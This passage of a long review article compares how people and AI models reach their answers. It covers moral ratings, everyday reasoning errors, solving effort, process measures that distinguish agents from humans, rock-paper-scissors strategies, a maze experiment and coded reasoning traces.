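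Centaur's ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.99 on the original descriptions and 0.61 on the edited ones. After an edit, people's average rating changed by 2.20 points, Centaur's by 1.25, and that of GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024) by 0.42. For example, when a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to free rightfully convicted prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 3.86 to 3.81.

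These results show that a near-perfect correlation with human judgments can be weak evidence that a model reaches them as people do. On the original items, people and models agreed that rescuing a kitten is good and shaking a baby is bad, but a solver could reach those verdicts in many ways. The edited items separated solvers that took account of the changed word from those that relied mostly on the rest of the sentence. Centaur's extra training seems to have made no difference here, since the original Llama did about as well (0.99 and 0.64). The models were from 2024 or earlier, or built on one that was, so newer models may well handle such edits better.

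*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) argues more broadly that Centaur's makers did not test it severely enough, and that it lacks basic limits of human thinking, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. People forget things partly because they can hold only a few items in mind. A model without that limit might learn to predict how often they forget, but it would have to do so by a different process.

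### Do people match patterns too?

Critics often cite mistakes caused by small changes in wording as evidence that a language model is only matching patterns. They assume that people do something different. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption with 142 people and 46 language models.

They wrote 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The problems fell into eleven categories, including changes to objects and directions relative to a person or the compass. In each category, some problems asked for the outcome of an event, and others gave the outcome and asked for a missing part of the situation.

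People were right only 71% of the time, and irrelevant details affected their answers. They did better on compass problems about a distant city (64%) than on similar problems about a nearby object such as a painting (58%). In a follow-up set of problems, 79% correctly said that coffee on a table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave the correct answer when the problem was about stew instead of coffee.

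The models had similar difficulties. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, fitted people best. Across the 22 combinations of category and form, the strength of its preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. But it was right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate, scoring 90% and 87%, well above people, but they matched people's pattern of errors less closely because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made.

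Training may widen this gap. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant made it worse at mimicking people, with a larger effect in each new generation. This kind of training can't fully explain Studdiford and Lupyan's result, because gemma-4-12b had also gone through it.

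The correlation of 0.89 is between averages for whole groups of problems. It shows that the same kinds of problem were hard for the model and for people, which might be true of almost any solver. Tracking compass directions while somebody turns around, for example, leaves more room for error than reasoning about pouring water into a cup. The follow-up problems were a tougher test because each set changed only the object involved. On these, the correlation between gemma-4-12b and people was 0.40, so the model's preferences accounted for about a sixth of the variation in people's accuracy. That is still notable, because there is no obvious reason why stew should be harder to reason about than coffee.

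Studdiford and Lupyan take the shared errors as evidence that people also rely heavily on pattern matching, by which they mean responding to the whole situation, including its particular objects, and drawing on whatever knowledge those objects bring to mind. A solver using an abstract "world model" would instead represent only what matters to the outcome, and so would treat coffee and stew alike.

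The researchers did rule out some simpler explanations. In a second group, participants who got a problem wrong saw it again later in the session. Getting a problem wrong the first time raised the odds of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84, and some people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Random guessing or a brief lapse of attention would not produce these results. The researchers also could not explain the match between models and people by how common the word sequences were.

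The stew problem, however, has another explanation. People expect the details in a story to be relevant, so when they read that Ali turned on the stove, they may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. They would be less likely to assume this about coffee, which people seldom heat on a stove. Somebody who reasoned this way would be using a fairly rich model of kitchens and of why people tell stories, and would still give the "wrong" answer. Studdiford and Lupyan could reply that what they mean by pattern matching includes such background knowledge. But if the term covers any use of knowledge about particular objects, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their claim.

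The researchers also studied the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads mainly affected the answer when an irrelevant object changed, and others when the relation that determined the right answer changed. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant objects reduced the model's match with people much more than switching off the others. Switching off the heads that responded to the relation reduced the match less than switching off heads at random.

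This is good evidence about why the models' answers resemble people's. If people's answers vary with irrelevant objects, a model that can no longer respond to those objects should match people less well. But switching off the same heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance may be due to greater overall damage to the model. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about what happens in people, whom the researchers could not examine in this way.

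The resemblance may also come from training on human text, since people probably write about stew on stoves much more often than stew going cold on tables. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract causes, since someone who makes one of these mistakes can step back and recognise it. But their results undermine the common argument that a model isn't reasoning if it makes errors when irrelevant details change. If people make the same errors, the errors alone can't show a lack of reasoning.

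### Taking longer over the same problems

People and models can also be compared by how much effort each problem takes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and they produce more text for some problems than for others. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT tested whether people also take longer to solve those problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes the study.

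The researchers gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types including arithmetic and intuitive reasoning. They timed people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens (words and parts of words) in the reasoning trace, because a model's running time depends heavily on its hardware.

Within each type of problem, the models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer to solve. The types that took people longest were also the ones on which the models used the most tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models, and the ARC challenge was the most demanding. In ARC puzzles, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Fedorenko called the convergence striking, because the people who build these models aren't trying to make them solve problems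 as humans do.

Two other studies found similar links. Studdiford and Lupyan report that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning traces for everyday problems that people more often got wrong, even after controlling for problem category. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to predict how long people took over nearly four million choices, reasoning that people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama's. Both figures include variation explained by separate adjustments for different groups of responses, so Centaur's uncertainty alone explains less than 87%.

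Two solvers can take longer on the same problems while using different steps, because some problems need more work under almost any method. Suppose two people look for a name in an alphabetical list. One reads from the top. The other looks at the middle name, works out which half the target is in, and repeats this with that half. For lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 names, the first person checks at most 10, 100 and 1,000 names, and the second at most 4, 7 and 10. Both take longer on longer lists, so ranking the lists by effort would give the same order for both people.

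These methods, like the two ways of adding up numbers, can be told apart by how quickly the effort grows. Sternberg's memory experiment relied on this kind of comparison. A similar study of reasoning models could vary one feature of a problem, such as the number of items to keep track of, and compare how people's times and the models' token counts grow. Correlations within one type of problem come closer to this than correlations between types do, because types such as arithmetic and grid puzzles differ in many ways at once. But even problems of the same type can differ in overall difficulty, which alone could produce the correlation.

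De Varda and Fedorenko do not claim that the models recreate human intelligence. They still want to know whether models represent information as the brain does, and how those representations lead to solutions. It is also unclear whether the models can handle problems that require knowledge of the world that is not explicit in their training texts. Token counts may also be a poor measure of the number of steps in the underlying computation. De Varda notes that reasoning traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and thinks the computation that matters is probably not done in language.

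## Experiments that measure process when performance is equal

When an AI system and a person get different scores, it is hard to tell whether they use different methods or whether one is better at the same method. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying tasks on which both do equally well. Rmus and colleagues did this with thirty short tasks in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*.

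Part of the four researchers' motivation was that language models can now pass the Turing test. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes experiments in which judges took models with the right prompts for human as often as they did real people. Three of the four researchers work for the company Roundtable, whose *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* proposes a "Process Turing Test" instead, which a machine would pass if nobody could distinguish its way of working from a person's.

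### The thirty tasks

One of the tasks is an image CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The other 29 come from psychology and include recalling strings of digits, following moving dots, judging whether a tower of blocks will fall, and accepting or rejecting an unfair split of money. Each task has at most ten rounds and takes less than a minute. Software generates new items every time, so memorised answers don't help.

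Rmus and colleagues recruited 100 people online and kept the results of 97, excluding runs affected by technical problems. Three agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each went through the tasks 50 times on the same web pages as the people. At each step, an agent received a screenshot and replied with a single action, such as a click at given coordinates, which other software carried out in the browser. The researchers then calculated one score for each task and 129 process measures in total.

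The CAPTCHA had two versions. In one, the solver selects every picture in a grid that shows a certain object. In the other, the grid divides a single picture, and the solver selects every tile that contains part of the object. People and agents did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.77). But they differed in whether they clicked the tiles in sequence, how often they changed direction, and how often they selected too many tiles. Clicking the same tiles in a different order gives the same score.

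The Iowa Gambling Task is a card game with four decks. Two pay well at first but lose more in the long run, while the other two pay less and are safer. The score is the money a player earns. The process measures include how often the player stays with a deck after a win, how often they switch after a loss, how evenly they spread their draws across the decks, and how much their preference for the safe decks grows during the game.

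Suppose, to simplify, that every draw from a safe deck pays $50. A player who stays with one safe deck after every win and a player who switches between the two safe decks after every win both earn $500 in ten draws.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), five language models scored higher than people in this game and learned faster which decks were better. The models also generally reacted more strongly to the outcomes of their draws. Tasks with matched scores are useful because a difference in method is difficult to separate from a difference in skill when both appear together.

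### How far apart were people and agents?

The researchers used two statistics to compare people with agents. *Cohen's d* expresses the difference between two groups as a multiple of the usual spread within a group:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

Suppose people stay with a deck after 60% of their wins on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If an agent averages 75% with the same spread, d is 1. If both sets of results follow a bell curve and we pick one person's run and one of the agent's runs at random, there is about a 76% chance that the agent stayed after a larger share of its wins.

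The other statistic, *AUC* (area under the curve), measures how well a classifier, a program that learns from examples, can tell agent runs from human runs. It is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen agent run as more agent-like than a randomly chosen human run. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the example above, a classifier based only on staying after a win would have an AUC of 0.76.

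The agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. This does not prove that they performed equally, but the differences were small, with a median d of 0.08, compared with 1.29 on the other 17 tasks. Many of the tasks on which agents did worse than people used moving images, and Rmus and colleagues think the agents struggled because they saw only snapshots.

On the 13 matched tasks, classifiers that used only the score had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while those that used the process measures averaged 0.88. The process classifiers averaged 0.87 on the unmatched tasks, so agents were no harder to recognise when they scored as well as people. Roundtable also reports no correlation across the tasks between similarity in score and similarity in process.

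The comparison somewhat favours the process measures, because each task had only one score but, on average, more than four process measures. Some of the process measures are also really scores for parts of a task, such as how accurately a solver recalls the first, middle and last items of a list. These partial scores can still be evidence of different methods. If two people each remember six digits out of eight, but one forgets digits from the middle and the other from the end, they may well be memorising in different ways.

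The classifiers were trained and tested on runs by the same three models, so an AUC of 0.88 shows that they could recognise those models, but not that they had found something all AI agents have in common. Testing them on a model they had never seen would help answer that question. It would also be useful to know how well such a classifier can separate two groups of people, such as younger and older adults. If it did so nearly as well, the gap between people and agents would seem much less remarkable.

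### Which models were closest to people?

Rmus and colleagues also tested Centaur, the language model trained to predict human choices. Two of the four researchers, Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, had helped to make it. Centaur reads only text, so the team chose three tasks that were easy to put into words:

- the Iowa Gambling Task
- a card-sorting task, in which the player works out a hidden sorting rule that changes during the game
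- a tile task, in which the player uncovers numbers in two rows before deciding which row has the higher average

Each model's score is the average absolute value of d between people and that model across all process measures. A lower score means that the model behaved more like people.

| Model | Tile task | Iowa Gambling Task | Card sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
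| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

Centaur was closest to people on average but did not match them. Two random samples of a hundred people from the same population would differ by only about 0.11 on this measure.

Similarity to people also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Claude's choices in the gambling game hardly overlapped with people's, yet in card sorting it was closer to people than Centaur was. GPT-5 was close to people in the tile task but far from them in the other two. With only ten process measures across the three tasks, a few unusual habits can greatly change a model's average.

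That matters for the study's finding that Qwen, a very small model, was more human-like on average than the three frontier models. Roundtable takes this as evidence that models are becoming more capable without becoming more human. That may be right, but one small model and three tasks are limited evidence. If we leave out the gambling game, Claude is slightly more human-like than Qwen.

The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish people from ordinary language models on these three tasks, then gave it runs by Centaur. It classified 79% of them as human, compared with at most 20% for any other model. In an appendix analysis that covers more models, the figure for Centaur was 44%. The classifier was not trained on Centaur in either analysis, so it may have labeled some runs human because they differed from those of the models it was trained on, rather than because they resembled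 human runs.

### Can a model learn to match the measures?

Rmus and colleagues also tested whether training a model on people's process measures as well as their choices would bring it closer to people. They trained one copy of Qwen to imitate people's choices on a task and another to match their process measures too.

On the measures used in training, the copy trained only on choices had an average distance of 0.62 from people, while the copy also trained on process measures had a distance of 0.06. On other measures from the same tasks, the distances were 0.66 and 0.32, respectively. But on tasks the models had not been trained on, they were 0.63 and 0.73. The original Qwen had a distance of 0.86, so most of the gain from training on process measures had disappeared.

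If the model had learned to approach decisions as people do, its resemblance to them should have carried over better to new tasks. It seems to have learned mainly to reproduce certain statistics of human play. So if a model is trained to match people on process measures, the match is weak evidence that it shares their process, just as Centaur's agreement with human choices is.

The advantage of training on process measures was also less clear in larger models. With 32 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, the model trained only on choices had a distance from people of 0.25 on the trained measures, compared with 0.23 for the model also trained on process measures. Both were again much further from people on new tasks, at about 0.6.

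Roundtable argues that its test will work as long as AI developers don't know which measures it uses. The results on new tasks support this for the models in the study, but they can't show what a developer might achieve by training a model on hundreds of tasks at once.

### What else could explain the gap?

Some of the differences between people and agents may come from how the agents were connected to the web pages. People saw a continuous display and moved a mouse, while the agents saw still images and returned one action at a time. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that cursor movements and click timing could distinguish agents from people on a variety of web tasks, and traced the difference to the software that produces an agent's clicks. Several of the process measures in the thirty tasks, such as the smoothness of cursor movements and the timing of taps to a rhythm,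 could easily be affected by the same kind of software, in which case they would reflect the scaffold more than how the model solves problems.

The interface can't explain everything. An agent can stay with a deck or switch regardless of how its clicks reach the browser. The three agents also differed greatly from one another in the gambling game, even though they used the same interface.

People and agents also received different instructions, which makes their results harder to compare. In the tile task, people learned from their instructions that they would lose points for each tile they uncovered, but the agents' prompt did not mention a penalty. Unless the penalty was visible on the page, an agent could well uncover more tiles for that reason alone. This matters because the process measures for this task were based on the number of tiles. In a test of visual memory, people saw coloured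 squares disappear and then had to click where one of them had been. The agents' prompt referred to two images, one with the squares and one without, so an agent could apparently look up the position that people had to remember, which would make it a different task.

An agent's memory also affects how human-like its behaviour is. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tested agents on 23 psychology tasks with and without a record of what they had done earlier in the task. It scored how well their behaviour matched people's on a scale where 0 is no better than random choice and 1 is as good as a model of human behaviour. The average score was 0.664 without the record and 0.885 with it. Both conditions used the same models, so the difference came from the scaffold.

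The human sample was fairly small and came from a single recruitment website. Rmus and colleagues acknowledge this and use "human-like" to mean similar to these participants, not to people in general. The sample is large enough to detect the bigger differences they found, but people of other ages or backgrounds might play differently.

Roundtable also has a conflict of interest, since it sells a service that tells people from machines. Its staff had already argued in *AI Capability isn't Humanness* that AI systems would become less human-like as they improved. These are good reasons to want other groups to repeat the experiment. However, the researchers did publish evidence that training can defeat their classifiers under some conditions, which is unlikely to help the company sell its service.

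Finally, the figures are for models from 2025. The results in *mini-psych-agent* are from November 2026, but they come from different tasks and a different measure of similarity, so we can't infer from them whether newer models would be harder to distinguish from people on the thirty tasks.

### Writing out the strategies

A classifier can show that two players behave differently without identifying the strategy either one uses. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to describe players' strategies explicitly in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used records of 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents, and had four language models play the same opponents under similar conditions. Each game lasted 300 rounds, and all fifteen opponents had patterns that a player could exploit. For example, some usually played the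 move that would have beaten the player's previous one.

The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises programs, to find programs that predicted each player's next move. They treated the 411 people as one player. For each player, they selected the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

The programs for people and for the three stronger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1) had the same two main parts. One part tracked how successful each move had been, given what both sides had played in the previous round. The other predicted the opponent's next move. The programs differed mainly in how they made that prediction. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors overall. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often each move had followed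 each other move, and the program for GPT-5.1 kept an even more detailed record.

Suppose an opponent repeatedly plays rock, then paper, then scissors. Overall counts don't help predict its next move, because it plays each move a third of the time. Counting what follows each move soon shows that paper comes after rock. A player using the program for people could still learn to win, because that program also tracks which moves do well after each combination of moves. But learning would probably take longer, because the player has to learn about nine combinations rather than the opponent's three possible previous moves.

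The actual games fit this explanation quite well. The three stronger models won more often than people overall because they found the opponents' patterns sooner. By the later rounds, people were winning about as often as the models against the opponents with fixed patterns. Someone who looked only at those rounds would miss the difference in how the players had learned.

The difference between the strategies is modest when measured by how well each program predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans* reports that Gemini's own program typically assigned a probability of 0.507 to the move Gemini made, compared with 0.476 for the program for people and 0.333 for random guessing. The program for people therefore improved on guessing by about four-fifths as much as Gemini's program did, after the researchers had adjusted its parameters to fit Gemini's games.

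Wang and colleagues, who all worked for Google during the study, describe the programs as hypotheses and don't claim that people or models run them. The comparison is also uneven because one program had to cover hundreds of people, who may have used many different strategies, while each language model had its own. If some people track sequences and others don't, a single simple program might describe neither group correctly. The researchers add that expert players would probably track their opponents in more detail than the average person.

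Results like these can also go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of a ten-round version of the game in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. The newer models' advantage over people is therefore recent.

### Giving a network human limits

Neither of these experiments explains why people use the strategies they do. People may choose methods that work within their limited memory and attention. To test this, researchers can add similar limits to an artificial network, since they can't remove them from a person.

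Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, did this with an H-shaped maze. A ball enters the crossbar from above, becomes invisible, and turns left or right. At the end of the crossbar it turns up or down, then stops at one of four exits. The player hears a click when the ball enters the crossbar, when it turns up or down, and when it stops. The maze's arms differ in length and the ball moves at a constant speed, so the player can work out the route from the time between clicks.

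Suppose the ball would take 0.5 seconds to travel along the left side of the crossbar and 0.75 seconds along the right. The player judges the gap between the first two clicks to be 0.6 seconds, which is closer to the time for the left side. The next gap seems to be 0.875 seconds. Both exits on the left are 0.625 seconds away, while one exit on the right is exactly 0.875 seconds away.

The researchers considered several strategies, three of which would work like this:

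- An *optimal* player compares both gaps with all four routes at once and chooses the exit on the right.
- A *hierarchical* player decides on the left after the first gap, never reconsiders, and has to guess between the two exits there.
- A *counterfactual* player also decides on the left, but notices that neither exit fits, goes back, and chooses the exit on the right.

With perfect memory, counterfactual players would give the same answers as optimal ones, so their answers couldn't reveal which strategy they used. But people have to recall the first gap to reconsider it, and their recall is imperfect, so the two strategies lead to different patterns of errors.

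Ramadan and colleagues measured how accurately each participant could judge short intervals, and used this to predict the errors that participant would make under each strategy. The counterfactual strategy best fitted the choices of the 47 participants. The researchers also tracked the eye movements of four other people in the laboratory. They tended to look left or right early on, and were more likely to look back to the other side later if their first look was in the wrong direction. This sample is very small, but the eye movements are separate evidence for the same strategy.

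In further experiments, people did poorly when they had to follow four invisible balls at once, which MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025) compares to having four conversations at the same time. Their judgements were also less precise when they heard the clicks before seeing the maze and had to rely on memory. In another version, players could reveal a hidden half of the maze after hearing the clicks. When the right exit was in that half, people with better memory for the clicks were more likely to reveal it, although this accounted for only about 18% of the variation between participants.

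The researchers then trained small neural networks on the maze with different combinations of three constraints. One made the network attend to one side of the maze at a time. Another made its record of the gaps less accurate whenever it went back to reconsider. The third trained it to choose the exit that best fitted its own imprecise measurements, rather than the exit the ball took.

Networks that could attend to the whole maze behaved like the optimal player, while networks that could attend to only one side at a time behaved like the hierarchical player. When also trained to rely on their own measurements, the one-side networks learned to switch sides and did about as well as the optimal player. The networks with all three constraints behaved most like the counterfactual player, and so most like people.

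Part of this result was built in because, as Ramadan and colleagues acknowledge, the limit on attention in effect forces a network to solve the maze one stage at a time. But they did not specify how often a network should go back and reconsider. The networks learned to do so more often when the first decision was difficult, and less often when their memory was worse. Their strategy changed gradually from behaving like the optimal player when memory was very accurate to hardly ever reconsidering when it was very poor.

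This suggests that people's problem-solving steps are partly a way of coping with human limits. A model without those limits may not need the same steps to learn the same task and get similar results. But the networks in this experiment were small and trained only on the maze, so they are weak evidence about language models, which learn from human text and might pick up human strategies they don't need.

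The maze also has only two decisions, and people may combine strategies in ways the researchers did not test. The researchers did test one mixed strategy, in which the player ignores the first gap whenever the two sides of the crossbar are too similar to tell apart, but it fitted people's choices less well than the counterfactual strategy. They plan to train monkeys on the maze and record the animals' brain activity during the task to narrow down the remaining possibilities.

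## Comparing written reasoning with people thinking aloud

People can say what they are thinking while they solve a problem, and many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers can compare the two by labelling the same kinds of step in transcripts of the speech and in the models' reasoning traces. For example, someone adding the numbers from 1 to 100 might say that 1 and 100 make 101, and so do 2 and 99, which a researcher would label as recognising a pattern. If the person then tried the method on the numbers from 1 to 10, the researcher would label that as checking.

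This should reveal more about the steps than scores or solving times do, provided that people and models report their steps accurately.

### Coding speech and traces for the same elements

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from research in cognitive science:

- Four are standards that reasoning should meet throughout, such as not contradicting itself.
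- Five are ways of controlling one's own reasoning, such as choosing a strategy or judging whether one knows enough to solve the problem.
- Seven are ways of organising information, such as in a sequence, in a hierarchy or by cause and effect.
- Twelve are operations, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step, and *forward chaining*, which means reasoning from known facts towards the goal.

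The first version of the study, from November 2025, covered 171,485 traces from 17 models but only 54 from people. An expanded version added a better comparison, in which people and models worked on the same 30 problems. Ten were maths or science problems told as stories, ten required diagnosing a problem and suggesting a remedy, and ten were complex cases with no single right answer. The researchers collected 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 people, and one trace per problem from each of 15 models.

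GPT-4.1 did the coding by marking the passages that showed each element and scoring the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). To develop its instructions, two people scored each transcript in an earlier, smaller set, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores. The same people then reviewed GPT-4.1's coding over several rounds of revision, but this was not a fully independent check because their judgements had shaped the instructions. GPT-4.1 may also recognise the elements more easily in written text than in transcribed speech.

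One task in the first version was to design a reform of how the United States pays for health care. It had to reduce waste and fraud, improve quality and make care more centred on patients. The researchers coded parts of one participant's transcript like this:

| What the participant did | Element |
|---|---|
| Planned to rank health systems on the three goals and pick the best overall | Decomposition and strategy selection |
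| Decided that a web page from Columbia University's school of public health looked reliable | Context awareness |
| Picked out the page's statement that there are four types of health system | Selective attention |
| Added up the ranks to give each system a single score | Abstraction |
| Was surprised that paying doctors directly, without insurance, came out best | Self-awareness |

The model DeepSeek-R1 also began by breaking the problem down, but then described the faults of the current system, which has many separate payers. The model's trace was about a third as long as the participant's transcript.

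The participant could search the web, whereas the researchers thought that models relied more on remembered facts for such questions. The judgement about the web page may therefore reflect a difference in tools more than in reasoning. It is also debatable whether surprise at a result counts as self-awareness, which the researchers define as assessing one's knowledge and abilities and whether one can solve the task.

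### What people did more of

In a small hand-coded sample from the first version, people showed more abstraction than models (strongly present in 54% of their transcripts, against 36% of the models' traces) and more self-awareness (49% against 19%). But in the expanded version, 25 of the 28 elements, including abstraction, were more common in models after an adjustment for length. Only self-awareness and context awareness (taking account of one's circumstances and the other people involved) were clearly more common in people. The two versions used different problems and scoring, but the larger one doesn't support the idea that people's spoken reasoning is more abstract.

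Even the result for self-awareness is less clear than it looks, because the models did much better on the problems than the people did. GPT-4.1 judged 38% of the people's answers correct, and the paper's averages imply that it judged about 80% of the models' answers correct. The table shows average scores from Kargupta and colleagues for all answers and for correct answers only.

| Element | People, all | Models, all | People, correct | Models, correct |
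|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Abstraction | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Sequential organisation | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.80 |

Models showed slightly more self-awareness than people on correct answers, but people showed more on wrong answers, partly because some of them remarked that they were bad at this type of problem. Several other gaps between models and people also shrink a lot when we look only at correct answers. The gap in forward chaining, for example, falls from 0.58 to 0.16. Much of the apparent difference in process may therefore reflect how often each group got the answer right.

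The gap in context awareness may exist partly because people and models understood their role differently. In one problem, "you" feel hurt because a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. One participant answered as the hurt friend and talked about why prompt replies mattered to them. The model Olmo-3-7B wrote about the situation "the user described". Both decided that the friends had different communication styles, and neither seems to have reached that conclusion in an unusual way.

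Comparing the maths and science stories with the open-ended cases shows a more convincing difference between people and models. On the open-ended cases, people paid slightly more attention to their goals (up 0.09) and their own limits (up 0.11), while models paid less attention to both (down 0.39 and 0.16). Models also checked their work much less on these cases, while people checked about as much on both types of problem. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves through training that rewarded verifiable answers, so they do less of it when there is nothing definite to verify. Differences in overall skill can't easily explain this result, because it compares each group with itself on two types of problem.

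These findings apply to models whose developers publish their full traces. The researchers left out commercial models such as Gemini because they show only summaries of their reasoning. The fifteen models are also not independent cases, since many were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

### Telling models how to reason

Models typically began with forward chaining, but their more successful traces tended to begin with selective attention, picking out the relevant features of the problem before trying to solve it. Kargupta and colleagues identified the sequence of elements associated with success for each type of problem. They then had another model turn that sequence into written advice, which they placed before the question.

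The advice raised the accuracy of the five strongest models from 59.0% to 64.3%. These models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, where no solution satisfies everyone. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points on average. The improvements of "up to 60%" reported in the first version's abstract were the best results for single models on single types of problem, measured relative to their starting scores.

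The stronger models could evidently follow these sequences when told to, though they often didn't do so on their own. The sequence itself may not have caused the improvement, since other detailed advice might also have helped. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and may have scored orderly ones higher just for being orderly, which matters most for dilemmas. The advice also didn't necessarily make the models more human-like, because it came from successful model traces. However, the successful sequences for people and models shared five of their seven elements, so better reasoning may look fairly similar in both.

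### Asking for the rule behind an answer

Researchers can ask a solver for the rule it used instead of coding everything it writes or says. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles. As in ARC, the solver works out a rule from examples. The puzzles are easier than ARC's and cover sixteen concepts, such as "above and below" and "inside and outside".

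In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. A participant and Claude Sonnet 4 both gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fitted all the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

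The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect. Four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. The models could run Python code, and the researchers tested them on grids written as numbers and on grids shown as images.

| Model | Correct grids from text | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rules from images |
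|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. On the text version, o3 did about as well as people, but its correct answers were nearly four times as likely to come with such a rule. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. For example, they often got the size of the grid wrong. Scores alone would therefore overstate how similar the models were to people on the text version and understate how well they found the rules on the image version.

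The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, which leaves a large gap in the comparison with o3. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, people's share of such rules would rise from 7% to about 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the true difference could well be smaller than the measured 20 percentage points.

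People also never saw the numbers that stood for colours, so they couldn't have used Gemini's shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if given the text version. They reply that other researchers had used high scores on text versions as evidence of human-like abstraction. Beger and colleagues' results undermine that argument, but they are weaker evidence that people and models would use different rules given the same information.

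The models gave their stated rules as part of their answers, so these rules are also not reasoning traces. The grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined, but a model could find the grid in one way and then describe a different rule that fits it. The rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rule received the same classification all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles that could be compared.

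We can also test whether a solver has found a rule without asking it to state the rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to solve by the same rule. The best of the newer open models they tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If successes were spread at random, a model with 63% accuracy would solve all ten only about 1% of the time, so the models probably found a reliable rule for some puzzles. On others, they may have found a rule that works only sometimes, or found the right rule but applied it incorrectly on some grids.

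### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Another example from Kargupta and colleagues shows why we should be careful about taking a trace at face value. The task was to decide whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. They can't, because the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one black and one white square. One participant explained this in 166 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632. It wrongly wrote that the colours alternate along the diagonal, and later concluded that the task was impossible while claiming that the numbers of black and white squares were equal.

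The conclusion was right, but it doesn't follow from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The puzzle is famous, so the model may have memorized the answer and then generated reasoning to justify it. The participant may also have remembered the answer and just explained it better.

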